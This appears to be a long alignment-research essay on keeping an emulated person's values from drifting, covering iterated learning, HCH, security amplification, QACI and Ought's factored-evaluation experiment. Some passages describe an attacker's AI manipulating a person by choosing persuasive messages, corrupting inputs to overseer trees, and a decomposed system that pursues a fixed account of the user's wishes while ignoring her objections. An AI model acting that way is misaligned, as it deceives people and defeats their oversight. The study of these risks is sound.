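He gives the example of chili peppers, which contain a chemical that activates a pain channel in mammals. About a quarter of the world's adults now eat them routinely. Children who learn to like chili do so gradually and without compulsion, because they want to be like the people they admire. In an experiment with electric shocks, people who had watched somebody report little pain rated their stress lower and had lower, steadier heart rates, so their admiration for a tough model had changed their bodies' response as well as what they were willing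 to admit.

Hanson concludes that human preferences are surprisingly, but not completely, plastic. He finds this reassuring, because people in the future can probably learn to enjoy whatever their world requires of them. But it is a problem for anyone who plans to ask those people whether their world is good, because they might sincerely approve of it as a result of having learned to like it, as people learn to like chili.

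A society of deliberators would have its own sources of prestige. Suppose that Ruth's colleagues admire anyone who can defend a surprising conclusion. They give no credit for saying that torture is wrong because it hurts, but someone who finds a clever exception becomes famous. Students copy the famous person's tastes along with her methods. After a few generations, people might see discomfort with the exception as a sign of poor training, without anyone having argued for this norm.

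The main dispute is about how far such changes can go. Hanson argued that human culture can already express a very wide range of values, with no obvious limits. Emulations would inherit this flexibility and might add to it by modifying their brains, so he does not see why people who worry about drift should focus on AI. bgarfinkel, a researcher who posts on the EA Forum, replied that human biology creates at least very strong biases towards some values. He would not expect values to drift arbitrarily far without new technology. He thinks the values that changed when people took up farming changed mostly because of technological and economic conditions.

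Another participant in that discussion mentioned vegetarianism, which has been much more common in India than in China for centuries, even though southern China has a similar climate and crops. bgarfinkel agreed that nearly random cultural differences like this can be important and lasting, but thought that technology explained more over very long periods. He added that random drift might become relatively more important if selection weakened.

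His argument about biology is persuasive for ordinary humans. A culture that tried to make parents indifferent to their children would have to overcome the same resistance in every new generation. Uploads might lose this protection, because a society able to edit brains could remove the resistance once and copy the result.

### What happens to an idea that passes through many minds

Norms also change when older members teach newer ones. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out what happens when each person in a chain learns only from the previous person's behaviour. Their idealized learners follow Bayes' rule:

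P(h | d) ∝ P(d | h) × P(h)

P(h) is the learner's prior, or how likely she thinks hypothesis h is before she sees any evidence. P(d | h) is the probability of seeing the evidence d if h is true. The learner picks a hypothesis with the resulting probability P(h | d), then produces the evidence for the next learner. Griffiths and Kalish proved that in the long run the chance that a learner holds a hypothesis equals its prior probability, whatever the first learner in the chain believed.

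For example, suppose Ruth's society begins with a strict norm that people must keep promises to a copy even after the copy has ended. Newcomers find this odd. Before seeing any evidence, they give only a 30% chance that this is the norm and a 70% chance that the norm is a lax one, under which people may forget such promises. Each newcomer watches one decision by her predecessor. The second column shows the result if predecessors' decisions match their own norm 90% of the time, and the third shows the result if they match it 99% of the time.

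| Learners in the chain | Chance that the last one holds the strict norm (90% match) | Chance that the last one holds the strict norm (99% match) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 97% |
| 10 | 30% | 73% |
| 100 | 30% | 31% |

Better teaching delays the loss of the norm but doesn't prevent it. The norm disappears even though each newcomer draws the correct conclusion from what she has seen, because each one shifts it slightly towards what people like her already find natural. If the first generation of newcomers all have similar expectations, bringing in more of them just repeats the shift.

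Kalish and Griffiths tested the idea on people in another 2007 study with the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky. Students learned how the length of one bar predicted the length of another, and each student's guesses became the training examples for the next in a chain of nine. Some chains began with the rule that longer bars went with shorter ones, and others began with random pairs. Most of these chains still ended with the simple rule that longer bars went with longer ones. The experiment supports the mechanism, but it doesn't show how quickly moral norms would change, because people care more about promises than about the lengths of bars.

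Uploads can partly escape this because a copy of Ruth inherits her memories and does not have to learn her norms from scratch. Good records also help, because the proof assumes that newcomers see only the last person's behaviour. If every newcomer studies the original decisions and the reasons for them, the early evidence survives. But if newcomers read only the latest textbook, and its author read only the one before, the society is again a chain in which each generation learns only from the previous one.

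### Can deliberators avoid competing?

Competition can make values change even if people see what is happening. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* uses the term "evolutionary future" for one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more diseases than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people from the same land, so farmers tended to win when the two groups fought over it. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers died out or had to move or take up farming.

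Assadi points out that it may be too late to choose freely after digital minds have competed for jobs for a long time. By then, they may have evolved a greater commitment to work or a greater fear of doing it badly. If someone then stops the competition and asks them what they want, the competition will already have shaped their answers.

He also argues that people today may underestimate selection, because technology now changes conditions too quickly for any one way of life to win everywhere. If technology stopped changing, selection would have time to finish. This is a problem for Ruth's society, because freezing technology during the deliberation seems like an obvious safety measure. If its members still competed for resources, small advantages in copying would accumulate over a thousand stable years, as they do in the first table.

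Assadi names three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future:

- a world government that bans advantageous but unwanted practices
- strong coordination between several powers
- defence so much easier than attack that communities can ignore their rivals.

He does not commit to a probability, but shows how to calculate a minimum for anyone who thinks an evolutionary future is inevitable unless at least one of the three conditions is met. Someone who gives each condition a 50% chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed, should put the chance of an evolutionary future at 12.5% or more.

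In 2021 Christiano proposed decoupling deliberation from competition. Deliberation, as he used the word, included working out what we want, learning from each other and resolving disagreements. Competition includes making money, running political campaigns and fighting wars, and it pushes people to adopt whatever ideas help them win. Two rivals, Alice and Bob, could pause their competition while they think, but they would have to stop any economic development that might give one of them an advantage later. Christiano suggested that they let AI systems compete for them instead. If the systems do what Alice and Bob want and keep them safe, the two can take as long as they need to decide how to use the resources the systems have gained.

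Decoupling deliberation from competition could remove much of the selection among uploads, because Ruth would no longer need to become more like Victor to keep her place. Christiano acknowledges that it would also remove a check on bad thinking. A community with terrible habits of reasoning might reach insane conclusions about what to do with its resources, yet keep its full share instead of gradually losing influence to people with more accurate views. He suggests that careful deliberators should look for choices that would make them lose in open competition, and ask whether they still endorse them.

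How much communities need the discipline of competition depends on how many would go wrong without it. If only a few would, competition is a wasteful way to weed them out, but if nearly all would, removing it might stop progress altogether. Christiano sees little evidence that permanent backsliding would be widespread, but there is no historical example of a community that could think for centuries without having to earn a living or defend itself.

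The timing of agreements also matters. While Alice and Bob do not know who will end up more powerful, both have a reason to promise to treat the loser with respect. The winner no longer has that reason after winning. A society of uploads would therefore benefit from agreeing on how to divide computing time before anyone knows whose lineage will grow fastest.

### Arguments that imitate honest conversation

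Persuasion is hard to separate from deliberation because people need to talk to learn from each other. If Alice and Bob deliberate together, they can also use their conversations to mislead each other, so each has a motive to become smarter quickly and be the better manipulator. They could deliberate apart for a long time, but then they would learn nothing from each other, and neither would know whether the other had become hostile. Christiano does not claim to have a clean answer.

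Wei Dai, a frequent writer on these questions, challenged Christiano with a difficult case. An attacker tells his AI to talk to Christiano in the attacker's name, perhaps for years, to get Christiano to adopt some ideology and spread it to his friends. Each message looks like ordinary conversation about philosophy. The argument may contain a philosophical error that neither Christiano nor his own AI can find. Dai asked how an automated filter could distinguish this from a sincere discussion.

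An attacker can do a lot of damage just by choosing among messages that an honest friend might have written. Suppose each ordinary message moves Ruth's opinion of a creed by about one unit, and is as likely to move it up as down. After 100 messages, she will typically be about 10 units from where she started. Now suppose the attacker's AI drafts ten ordinary messages for each one it sends, and picks the one that will push her furthest towards the creed. The average push is then about 1.5 units, so 100 messages will move her about 150 units.

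Christiano replied that recognizing a manipulative message takes about as much skill as producing one. If Ruth has an AI as capable as the attacker's, it can predict that each message will push her towards the creed. After a few messages, it will detect the pattern and can warn her.

This defence works if Ruth's AI knows that honest messages would push in both directions. But if the creed is true, honest arguments will also tend to push her towards it. Her AI cannot see the nine drafts that the attacker discarded, so it may not be able to tell manipulation from good evidence. Christiano accepted that this could happen when the right conclusion depends on something that other people know and you and your AI do not. Deliberators will often be in that position, since they consult colleagues about questions they can't answer alone.

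Dai considered a filter that predicts what an uncompromised person would naturally say and treats anything unusual as possible evidence of an attack. He objected that if someone honestly changed her mind in an unexpected direction, her own AI might warn her that telling a friend would make her look compromised. Moral progress would then depend on what the filters predicted. People might also be unable to improve a bad filter together, because any suggested improvement might be part of an attack. Christiano preferred to judge a message's effects directly, without trying to decide whether the sender was compromised.

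He also thought that humanity could put off most moral deliberation until after the dangerous period of rapid technological change, and could tell its AI systems not to treat messages from untrusted people as evidence about what is good. That may be sensible advice for people today, but Ruth's thousand years are for the deliberation they would put off, so her society has to find out whom to trust while it deliberates.

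### What happens when people deliberate together

Experiments on human groups have found that discussion can drive people apart or bring them closer together, depending on how it is organized. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) put about sixty people from Colorado into ten groups, usually of six. Five groups came from liberal Boulder and five from conservative Colorado Springs. Each group discussed climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples, and tried to agree on a verdict. Members recorded their opinions privately before and after the discussion.

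The Boulder groups became more liberal on all three issues, and the Colorado Springs groups became more conservative. Private opinions within each group also became more alike, so members were not just agreeing in public to be polite. Psychologists use the term "group polarization" for this movement towards a more extreme version of the group's starting view.

This polarization has fairly simple causes. If five of six members lean one way, most of the arguments they know probably support that side, so most members hear new reasons for what they already thought. People who want the others' approval may move towards the opinion the group admires. Agreement also makes people more confident, and confident people tend to take stronger positions. A stronger position can be the correct one, but these pressures would have affected the groups in either city whichever side was right.

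America in One Room, a 2019 experiment, had a very different result. The organizers brought a nationally representative sample of 523 registered voters to Texas for a long weekend. People with different politics discussed immigration, health care and three other subjects in small moderated groups. They had briefing materials with arguments for and against each proposal, and they could question experts who disagreed with each other. A control group of 844 people answered the same surveys without attending. Fishkin, Siu, Diamond and Bradburn (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, reported that Democrats and Republicans who attended moved closer together on many of the most divisive proposals and came to dislike each other less.

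About a year later, Fishkin and other colleagues surveyed both groups again. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024), they found that attendees still voted differently from the control group, and they attributed this to greater political engagement. A weekend can therefore affect people's behaviour for at least a year. The follow-up is weaker evidence about their deeper values, since someone may vote differently just because she has started to follow the news.

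The two experiments differed in several ways, so they cannot show which feature mattered most. The mix of people probably mattered, since someone in a mixed group hears arguments that nobody in a like-minded group would raise. Moderators can stop one confident person from dominating, and balanced materials help when nobody in the group knows the best case for a view. The Texas groups also did not have to reach a joint verdict, so dissenters had less reason to give way.

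Shapiro (2017), in *Collusion in Restraint of Democracy*, argues that people with intense preferences and plenty of resources can too easily hijack institutions designed to encourage deliberation, and bargain for the results they want. He would rather have parties compete over their programmes. In a society of uploads, the member with the most computing time could spend a thousand hours preparing for each meeting while the others spent one hour. Giving every member equal speaking time would do little to correct this advantage.

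The features that helped in Texas would also be difficult to maintain for centuries. The organizers could draw on a large country for people who disagreed, and the participants went home on Monday, while Ruth's colleagues would have no other home to return to. By year 300, they would have heard each other's arguments many times, and even the moderators and the people who wrote the briefing materials would come from the same small society. The meetings might still follow every original rule, but the members could have become as like-minded as a group from Boulder or Colorado Springs. To preserve real disagreement, the engineers would probably have to hold some people back at the start and bring them in later, when they wouldn't yet share the group's assumptions.

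## Can short sessions and resets prevent drift?

Short sessions and resets can keep each copy of Ruth close to the person she was on her first day, but they can't stop a bad idea from spreading through whatever the copies pass on to each other. The engineers split a thousand years of work into a very large number of short sessions. They start every copy from the same snapshot, let her work for an hour or a day, and then end the run, so loneliness, boredom, self-editing and small faults in the emulation have no time to build up. Ruth's copies are similar to Sobel's adviser, who forgets each life before living the next, but they also have to cooperate on a single answer.

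Resets change how small risks add up. If Ruth works 2,000 hours a year for a thousand years, she needs two million one-hour sessions. Suppose each hour has a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting whoever is working. A single Ruth who ran continuously would have about a 14% chance of finishing with her values intact. With resets, about two sessions would be corrupted on average, but every session would still start from the original snapshot. The damage would then depend on what the corrupted copies wrote down and who reads it.

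### How a tree of copies answers a question

The simplest design is a relay, in which each worker leaves notes for the next. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, a guide by Ought, a research organization that studied how to divide up reasoning, describes workers who each have 15 minutes. A worker on her own can solve only 15-minute problems, but a chain of workers can work on one problem for much longer, as long as each has time to read the notes and add to them.

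A worker can also hand parts of her problem to other workers. In Ought's example, somebody asks her for 351 × 5,019. She asks one colleague for 300 × 5,019 and another for 50 × 5,019, and they reply 1,505,700 and 250,950. She asks a third to add those numbers to 5,019, and reports the total, 1,761,669. The colleagues can divide their own questions in the same way, which produces a tree of questions.

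A tree with no limit on its size is called HCH, which stands for "Humans Consulting HCH". *Humans Consulting HCH* (Christiano 2018) defines it using a man called Hugh, who has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano thought HCH was the best precise definition he knew of a person's "enlightened judgment", though he said it had plenty of problems.

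Suppose somebody asks a tree of Ruths whether to bring wolves back to an island where deer have no predators. The top copy decides she needs to know how much the deer suffer now, how much they would suffer with wolves, and how the change would affect the islanders. She puts each question to a new copy, who starts from the same snapshot and sees only her own question. The copy asked about current suffering can't answer in an hour either, so she asks one new copy how many deer starve in a typical winter and another how long it takes a deer to starve. They look it up and reply "about 300" and "several weeks". She tells the top copy that the main harm is slow starvation, which kills about 300 deer each winter. The top copy reads this with the other two answers and gives a verdict. Six copies have taken part, and none has worked for more than an hour.

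The top copy never read a description of a starving deer. The copy who did may have been upset, but her feelings ended with her session, and she passed only a number and a phrase up the tree. This protects the other copies if the description was manipulative, but if it was honest, the top copy lacks something that would have helped her judge.

A tree of this kind never produces an answer if every copy passes on the question unchanged, so the questions have to get smaller. One reader of Christiano's essay raised a more worrying possibility, a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. If the machine gave Hugh that answer, he would repeat it, so the machine would be imitating him correctly and would satisfy the definition. Christiano agreed that HCH may have several solutions when the questions have no natural stopping point. He thought that if one solution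 is bad, designers would have to rule it out themselves instead of counting on a method to find the right one.

### Hiding the question from the person who answers it

In HCH, Ruth still reads each question that reaches her. Meta-execution, another of Christiano's proposals, hides most of the question from her. It uses pointers, which are numbered labels for text she has not seen. As Ought explains it, a worker might receive the question "What action should we take in context #1?" If she opens #1, she learns only that it is a question that starts with word #2 and continues with words #3. She can open another label or ask other copies to describe parts of the text to her. So a tree of copies chooses each step that one copy would have chosen in HCH.

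Christiano illustrates the benefit with an agent that fails whenever it sees the phrase "not playing solitaire". If some copies each look at a single word and others combine their reports, the tree of copies might work out what a sentence means without any copy reading the whole sentence. To do harm, an attacker would have to find a message that leads the copies to produce the phrase themselves.

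Bad arguments are harder to break down. Someone eventually has to judge whether a conclusion follows from its premises, and a subtle mistake may look convincing at every level of detail. Christiano found it hard to imagine a plainly wrong argument that would survive repeated scrutiny, but he didn't rule it out. He later said that meta-execution can't work on its own, but still thought the general approach was plausible.

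### An argument that no copy would be corrupted

An hour may be long enough for corruption if Ruth reads the wrong thing, and a corrupted copy could mislead everyone above her. In an online discussion of Christiano's approach, one participant sketched an argument for expecting no corrupted copies at all. It resembles a mathematical proof by induction, which shows that the starting cases are safe and that safe cases lead only to other safe cases. Applied to Ruth, it has six steps:

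1. Take all the questions that could reach the tree from the outside world.
2. Find a reason to believe that these questions are very unlikely to change Ruth's values significantly in an hour.
3. Add every question she would ask while spending an hour splitting up one of them, then every question she would ask while splitting up those, and so on.
4. Find a reason to believe that she never purposely turns a safe question into a corrupting one.
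5. Protect the tree against corrupting questions that arise by chance, for example by running each session several times with small random differences and letting the copies vote.
6. Conclude that every question in the tree is safe, so that no copy of Ruth in it has drifted.

The argument is convincing for questions about the board game Go. No Go position is likely to change anyone's values, and splitting up a Go problem only produces smaller Go problems. For questions about the world, the participant guessed that almost no ordinary page of text could corrupt someone within an hour. Turning a harmless question into a harmful one would also take considerable effort, which Ruth wouldn't make unless she was already corrupted. The participant called the argument sloppy and wanted a much better basis than a guess before anyone ran such a system.

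Christiano makes a related argument in *Universality and security amplification*. He defines an attack as a series of messages that makes a person stop behaving cooperatively. Using ten copies of the person doesn't help, because the same attack will make all ten fail. He hopes that the simplest attack is more complicated than the simplest questions the tree needs. If so, the tree could break any dangerous question into pieces too simple to contain an attack.

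Christiano measures how complicated a question is by how unlikely someone writing random questions would be to produce it. A tester who wrote one every 30 seconds, for 40 hours a week, would write about 200,000 in a year, and ten testers would write 2 million. He thinks testers who concentrated on suspicious questions might find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would, so the ten testers' work could be equivalent to about 100 million random questions. He would feel fairly safe assuming that 100 million random questions contained no attack on a careful, well-briefed person, but fairly unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰.

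Passing such a test would be encouraging, but a large tree contains more questions than the testers would try. If they tried 100 million random questions and found no attacks, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 in 100 million. A tree with ten levels, in which each copy asks ten questions, has about 1.1 billion sessions. At that rate, about 33 of them would contain an attack, if the tree's questions were like the ones in the test. The engineers would need some way to stop those 33 copies from affecting the final answer.

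### How corruption could get in anyway

A critic in the same discussion gave three reasons to doubt the inductive argument. One is that it may not take a brilliant manipulator to write a corrupting page. Someone with a model of Ruth and fairly crude optimization software could try page after page on the model until one worked. Resets make this easier in one respect, because every copy of Ruth starts with the same weaknesses and no memory of earlier attempts, while a living person who nearly fell for a trick would be more careful next time.

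The participant had assumed that the outside world contained no powerful reasoners who could write such pages. The critic replied that the engineers would need a larger technological lead than this assumes, because even weak optimization might be enough to write them, and nobody knows how large a lead would be safe. The engineers could keep Ruth's snapshot secret, but an attacker might build a good enough model of her from her published judgments and letters.

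Notes between copies are also a risk. To do work comparable to years of thought, the copies have to tell each other what they have found. Suppose a subtle argument convinces one copy that promises bind nobody, and she reports this in good faith as an important discovery. She hasn't broken the rule in step 4, because she did not purposely turn a safe question into a dangerous one. Voting among slightly different runs may remove the mistake if she made it by chance. But if Ruth tends to find this argument convincing, most of the runs will make the same mistake and vote for it.

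The strange setting could make such mistakes more common. Every copy knows that her session will soon end and that she will never see what becomes of her work. She may become anxious, or unusually willing to believe that an hour of her life doesn't matter. A reset removes the mood, but the next copy may develop it again because she starts from the same snapshot in the same situation.

The third objection, which the participant thought was the most damaging to the argument's structure, is that the tree's answers go out into the world and may influence later questions. Step 2 covers questions that people would ask in a world without the tree. Once they have read its first answer, they may ask questions that nobody would otherwise have thought of, and the argument no longer shows that those are safe. Somebody could even use a series of innocent-looking questions to get help writing a corrupting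 page, then submit it. To rule this out, the engineers must either block all information from earlier answers, which makes the tree nearly useless for a long project, or show that the tree and the rest of civilization are safe together, which is a much bigger task than showing that one hour is safe.

The participant accepted all three points as reasonable and had no good response to them. The critic thought an argument of this sort might still work if there were no competitors, and so no need for efficiency, but expected it to be much trickier than the sketch suggested.

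### Can the tree go wrong if every copy is sound?

Even if the engineers solve all three problems and no copy's values ever change, the tree may still give an answer that Ruth would reject. Yudkowsky's *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* compares such a tree to a system that might understand Chinese even though none of its parts does. Similarly, a tree of well-meaning people need not be well-meaning as a whole unless something further guarantees it. Yudkowsky recalls Christiano describing people who each live for one day and contact each other by phone number, none of them aware of the overall picture.

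In Christiano's example of how this could happen, one copy answers the question "What does the user want?" and another works out which behaviour is best given that answer. Both questions sound harmless, but together they can produce a plan to pursue one written description of the user's wishes and ignore her when she objects. Christiano expects that good sense alone would not prevent this, and that the people in the tree would need to understand which kinds of optimization cause trouble.

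Ought suggests letting workers inspect a record of the whole tree. A copy of Ruth could ask whether any part of the tree had carried out a huge search, or where most of the effort went. But no copy can read more than a small part of the record, so understanding it is another large problem that the copies have to split up. If splitting up problems caused the mistake, the inspection may fail for the same reason.

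### QACI, a chain of imagined weeks

Question-answer counterfactual intervals, or QACI, apply short sessions to a plan that needs no uploads. Leake and Persson, of the alignment group Orthogonal, wrote out the proposal in formal mathematics. In a simplified version, the engineers put a large, distinctive file on Ruth's computer and give her a fixed period, say a week, to write a reply. They then ask an AI to work out what she would have written if the file had contained a different text of the same length. This treats Ruth's week as a function:

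answer = QACI(question)

The first question might ask for a good way to score possible actions. Ruth probably can't answer that in a week, but she doesn't have to. The AI reads her answer as a mathematical formula, which can contain another use of QACI with a new question. So she can write down her progress and make it the question for another imagined week. The Ruth of that week writes the question for the next one, and so on until one of them gives a final scoring of actions, which the AI tries to satisfy. She can also ask several questions at once, which turns the chain into a tree.

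Every Ruth in the chain starts her week in the same state, in the same house, with the same living relatives. Her interest in other people can't fade over three hundred years, because she is never more than a week from her starting point. No engineer has to run the sessions if the AI can predict their results well enough.

Drift can still enter through the work that each copy passes on. If the Ruth of week 40 accepts a bad argument, she may recommend it to the Ruth of week 41, who has only a week to check all the earlier work. Suppose the file holds a gigabyte of plain text, or about 170 million words. At 250 words a minute, Ruth could read about 600,000 words in a 40-hour week, less than 0.5% of the file. She would have to rely on an earlier copy's summary, which could be misleading if that copy was corrupted. Even honest summaries leave things out, and a warning that seemed minor in week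 3 may be missing by week 20.

Ruth may also end the chain, because the proposal lets her hand the question to any other process she can define, including a long deliberation without resets. If she becomes overconfident one week and does this, she will have no later week in which to reconsider. The engineers could forbid it, but they would then be deciding in advance that a chain of weeks is better than anything Ruth might invent.

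The AI might also predict the wrong person. In Leake and Persson's version, it has to find the file within a mathematical description of the universe, replace its contents and locate Ruth's reply in the future that follows. Each reply carries a signature, a code computed from the question and the answer, which helps the AI recognize it. Leake and Persson also prefer matches close to the expected time, because an attacker might create copies of the file to pass off its own replies as Ruth's. A small prediction error could be worse in a long chain than in a single week, since each imagined Ruth would read notes by the slightly wrong Ruth before her.

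When the AI is unsure which prediction is right, the proposal combines the scores from all of them, perhaps by averaging. One critic considered a case where 5% of the predictions come from hostile sources. Averaging would give those sources some influence over every decision. Choosing one prediction at random would have a 95% chance of avoiding them and a 5% chance of giving a hostile source full control, so it isn't obviously safer.

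### Ought's experiment with movie reviews

All these designs assume that people who see only small parts of a problem can solve it together. Ought (2020) tested a simple case with human participants. An expert read one of Roger Ebert's movie reviews and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. One such claim was that the film takes a progressive view of gender relations. The expert then used smaller claims and short quotations to argue for the claim, whether or not it was true. Another expert added quotations that counted against it.

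Each judge assessed one step of the argument without seeing the review, for example by estimating how likely a smaller claim was to be true given the quotations. At least four people judged each step, and the researchers combined their estimates. They accepted the main claim only if every step passed. The analysis covered 2,722 judgments across 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones.

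With no argument to look at, people were guessing. They judged 20 of 51 claims correctly, and their median estimate was 50% for true and false claims alike. Arguments helped, but the results depended heavily on how the researchers combined the estimates for each step:

| Estimate used for each step | Lowest estimate that passed | Accepted claims that were true | True claims accepted | All claims judged correctly |
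|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the lowest | 23% | 91% | 42% | 69% |
| A quarter of the way up | 50% | 60% | 50% | 59% |
| The median | 75% | 60% | 25% | 55% |

In the first row, only one of the 11 accepted claims was false, which looks good for a cautious designer. But the researchers chose that setting after seeing the data, and 11 claims are too few to measure the error rate well. They also tried shorter arguments that supported the main claim directly with quotations. With settings chosen the same way, 65% of judgments were correct, and the experiment could not show whether the extra level in the longer arguments made a real difference.

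In eight of the nine cases where the method wrongly accepted a claim, judges had failed to notice that important evidence was missing. For example, one false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations described "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats", which seem to fit. Anyone who had read the whole review would have known that the characters were adults, because one was a college graduate and other details also indicated their age, but no short quotation made that clear.

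Requiring every step to pass also makes it easy to reject good arguments. If judges accept each valid step 80% of the time, a valid four-step argument passes only 41% of the time. A valid 100-step argument would need about 99% acceptance per step to do nearly as well. A tree that handles a thousand years of philosophy would therefore need much more reliable members than this experiment had.

Copies of Ruth would disagree with each other less than strangers like these judges do, and the engineers could choose a more careful person and give her an hour for each step. But if she tended not to notice when evidence was missing, all her copies would have the same tendency. The experiment also gives no direct evidence about value drift, because nobody measured whether the judges' values changed, and a movie review is unlikely to change them.

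Evans (2020), one of the researchers, presented the work in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* as evidence on whether such approaches to AI alignment are viable. Some years later, Wei Dai commented that the results did not seem very conclusive and that he could find no update on the further experiments Ought had planned. Ought later published a software library and tutorial for splitting tasks among language models, but that work doesn't show that human copies could carry out a long moral inquiry this way.

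### How much may the copies remember?

The more the copies can pass on, the more they can learn from each other, but the more easily they can corrupt each other. Christiano describes a version of this trade-off in which a more guarded person in the tree makes the system less capable but more likely to reflect her interests. He considers it an open question whether a prudent person can make the system both capable enough and likely enough to reflect her interests.

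A reader asked how much people could achieve in a tree with ten levels if each person had one day and could ask ten questions. Christiano guessed that they might get from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, at least if they could use pointers, though he said that most people were less optimistic. The reader objected that one day isn't long enough even to become fluent in calculus. The tree would contain over a billion days of work, or about three million years, but no one in it would have studied anything for more than a day. A person who thinks for a hundred years also works on one small problem at a time, as defenders of the approach can point out, but she remembers the earlier problems, so she can notice when two distant parts of her work don't fit together.

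Christiano's figures for attacks suggest how narrow a safe channel might have to be. English text carries very roughly one bit per letter, because most letters are easy to guess from the ones before. By that measure, a phrase of about 27 letters is as hard to hit on by chance as one particular question out of 100 million. A sentence of 100 letters is comparable to one out of 10³⁰, and at that point Christiano would no longer feel safe. Random testing can therefore give the engineers confidence in very short messages but not in a page of notes. They would need some other reason to trust the notes, even if most long sentences are harmless.

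In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano imagines an "impoverished overseer", a person who answers only the billion most common questions, and asks whether enough copies of her could still work out anything that can be worked out. The copies would certainly lose some skills. A translator who has learned French by exposure can translate a sentence by reading it, but can't explain every step. If nobody in the tree may read a whole sentence, the copies may have to look words up in a dictionary, and the translation will get worse. Christiano credits this example to Wei Dai, and hopes the tree could make up for such losses by learning from people and other sources outside it.

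The same loss could affect values. *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, a reply to Christiano, extends the example to corrigibility, which it describes as roughly being helpful to the user and keeping the user in control. Like her French, a person's sense of what is helpful may be a skill she can use when she sees the whole situation but can't break into steps. Ruth might likewise recognize at once that a plan is cruel if she read all of it, yet find nothing wrong with any of the forty parts her copies examine. No copy would have drifted, but the tree's decision would leave out one of the values the engineers chose her for.

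Passing only short notes between sessions may also pull the answer back towards what Ruth believed on her first day. The chains of learners that Griffiths and Kalish studied similarly moved towards what their members already found natural. This pull could undo some kinds of drift, but it could also erase a moral discovery that took forty sessions to understand. The comparison is loose, because Ruth's copies can write down their reasons. A discovery is more likely to survive if its reasons fit in the notes and convince a newcomer within an hour.

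The engineers could compromise by updating the snapshot occasionally. They might let one copy study insect nervous systems for several years, save her new state and start later sessions from there. Those copies would have her knowledge and practised judgment without relying on notes, but they would also inherit any drift from those years. The risk then depends mainly on the number of updates and how much happens between them. With 20 updates and a 0.1% risk of lasting corruption at each one, Ruth has a 98% chance of keeping her values. But a longer period of study gives her more time to change, and if that raises the risk to 1% per update, her chance falls to 82%.

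## Can copies and earlier versions detect and correct drift?

Copies and earlier versions of Ruth can catch drift that happens by accident in one run, but they are much less reliable when an influence affects every copy the same way. They also struggle when a change is too complicated for the original Ruth to judge. All the methods rely on an accurate snapshot of her from her first day, so the engineers first have to make sure the snapshot doesn't change.

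### How to store a mind without errors

Errors occasionally occur in computer memory, for instance when a cosmic ray flips a bit from 0 to 1. The basic remedy is to store several copies of each bit and regularly reset them all to the majority value. The chance that random damage changes the majority falls exponentially with the number of copies, as Forethought explains in its paper on lock-in.

The paper links to a calculation for a petabyte of data (8 quadrillion bits). The calculation assumes that each bit has a 1.5 in 100 billion chance of flipping on any day, a rate for ordinary working memory, and that the computer resets the copies daily. The last column below follows this calculation, and the middle column uses the same assumptions for a thousand years. Nobody knows how large Ruth's snapshot would be, so the petabyte is only illustrative.

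| Copies of each bit | Wrong bits expected after 1,000 years | Wrong bits expected after a billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 billion | about half of them |
| 3 | 2 | 2 million |
| 5 | 0.0000000001 | 0.0001 |

A fire would destroy five copies kept in one building, so the calculation also assumes the data is spread over five sites. If each site has a 0.1% chance per day of losing its data, and staff replace any loss within a day, there is a 99.96% chance that at least one site has the data at every moment for a billion years. This takes 25 times the original storage, which is cheap if the engineers store only a few important minds this way. They would still need people or machines to supply electricity and replace old hardware, and a fault in the reset software could damage every copy at once.

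A similar method protects a mind while it is running. Several machines carry out each part of the computation, and the most common result becomes the input to the next part. The extra hardware grows with the logarithm of the number of operations, so it doubles when that number rises from a billion to a billion billion.

These safeguards guarantee only that the computers run Ruth's program correctly. Forethought points out that error correction doesn't protect against changes that come from processing data correctly. If Ruth reads the novel that turns altruists into egoists, a correctly running program will turn her into one. Five machines would agree on every bit of her new brain, and the storage system would preserve her egoism perfectly. Error correction would also miss a flaw in the emulation software, since every machine would reproduce it. The snapshot from year 1 still holds an altruistic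 Ruth, but she can't object until somebody runs her.

### Starting Ruth again to ask what she thinks

Forethought suggests that an institution could store its goals as one or more minds, and restart them from their stored state whenever it isn't clear how the goals apply. This would be a large improvement on writing the goals down. For example, people can't ask the Bible's authors about dilemmas that new technology has created.

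Suppose that in year 300 the working Ruths disagree about whether uploads may sell their memories. The engineers start the year-1 Ruth, explain the dispute and ask for her view. She has not spent three centuries in a strange environment, so only the facts she needs to answer could change her.

Those facts may take a long time to learn, and different summaries of them could lead her to different answers. Forethought therefore proposes starting many copies and giving each a different summary, with the evidence and arguments in a different order. The copies could compare their conclusions and advise on how to brief further copies. Forethought expects this to remove much of the arbitrariness, but perhaps not all.

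The paper also gives three grounds for suspecting that a better-informed version has drifted:

- Her wishes contradict values that the original stated so clearly that any sensible listener would notice.
- The original hears a short but faithful summary of what the later version wants, and is confident that it breaks a rule she never wanted broken.
- The later version's judgment depends on something that she herself considers irrelevant, such as the order in which she heard the arguments.

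Engineers could test for the last of these by changing the order and seeing whether the answer changes. Relying on the original's reaction to a summary is riskier, because leaving out facts can make good decisions sound terrible. For example, "A stranger cut open a sleeping child" is a true description of an operation that saved the child's life. Forethought recognizes this problem and says the institution would need either a strict definition of a faithful summary or a very high bar for the original to conclude that her successor must be wrong.

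Forethought tentatively prefers to check whether the Ruths who work for centuries intend to do what a central panel of interpreters would want. They don't need to match the original Ruth in every respect. A supervisor can test part of this by asking a working Ruth to predict the panel's answer to a question and then asking the panel. A worker who means to follow the panel will also ask it when she is unsure, whereas one who trusts her own slightly altered values may go ahead without asking. A mistaken panel would mislead everybody, so Forethought suggests having several panels and settling their disagreements before anyone acts.

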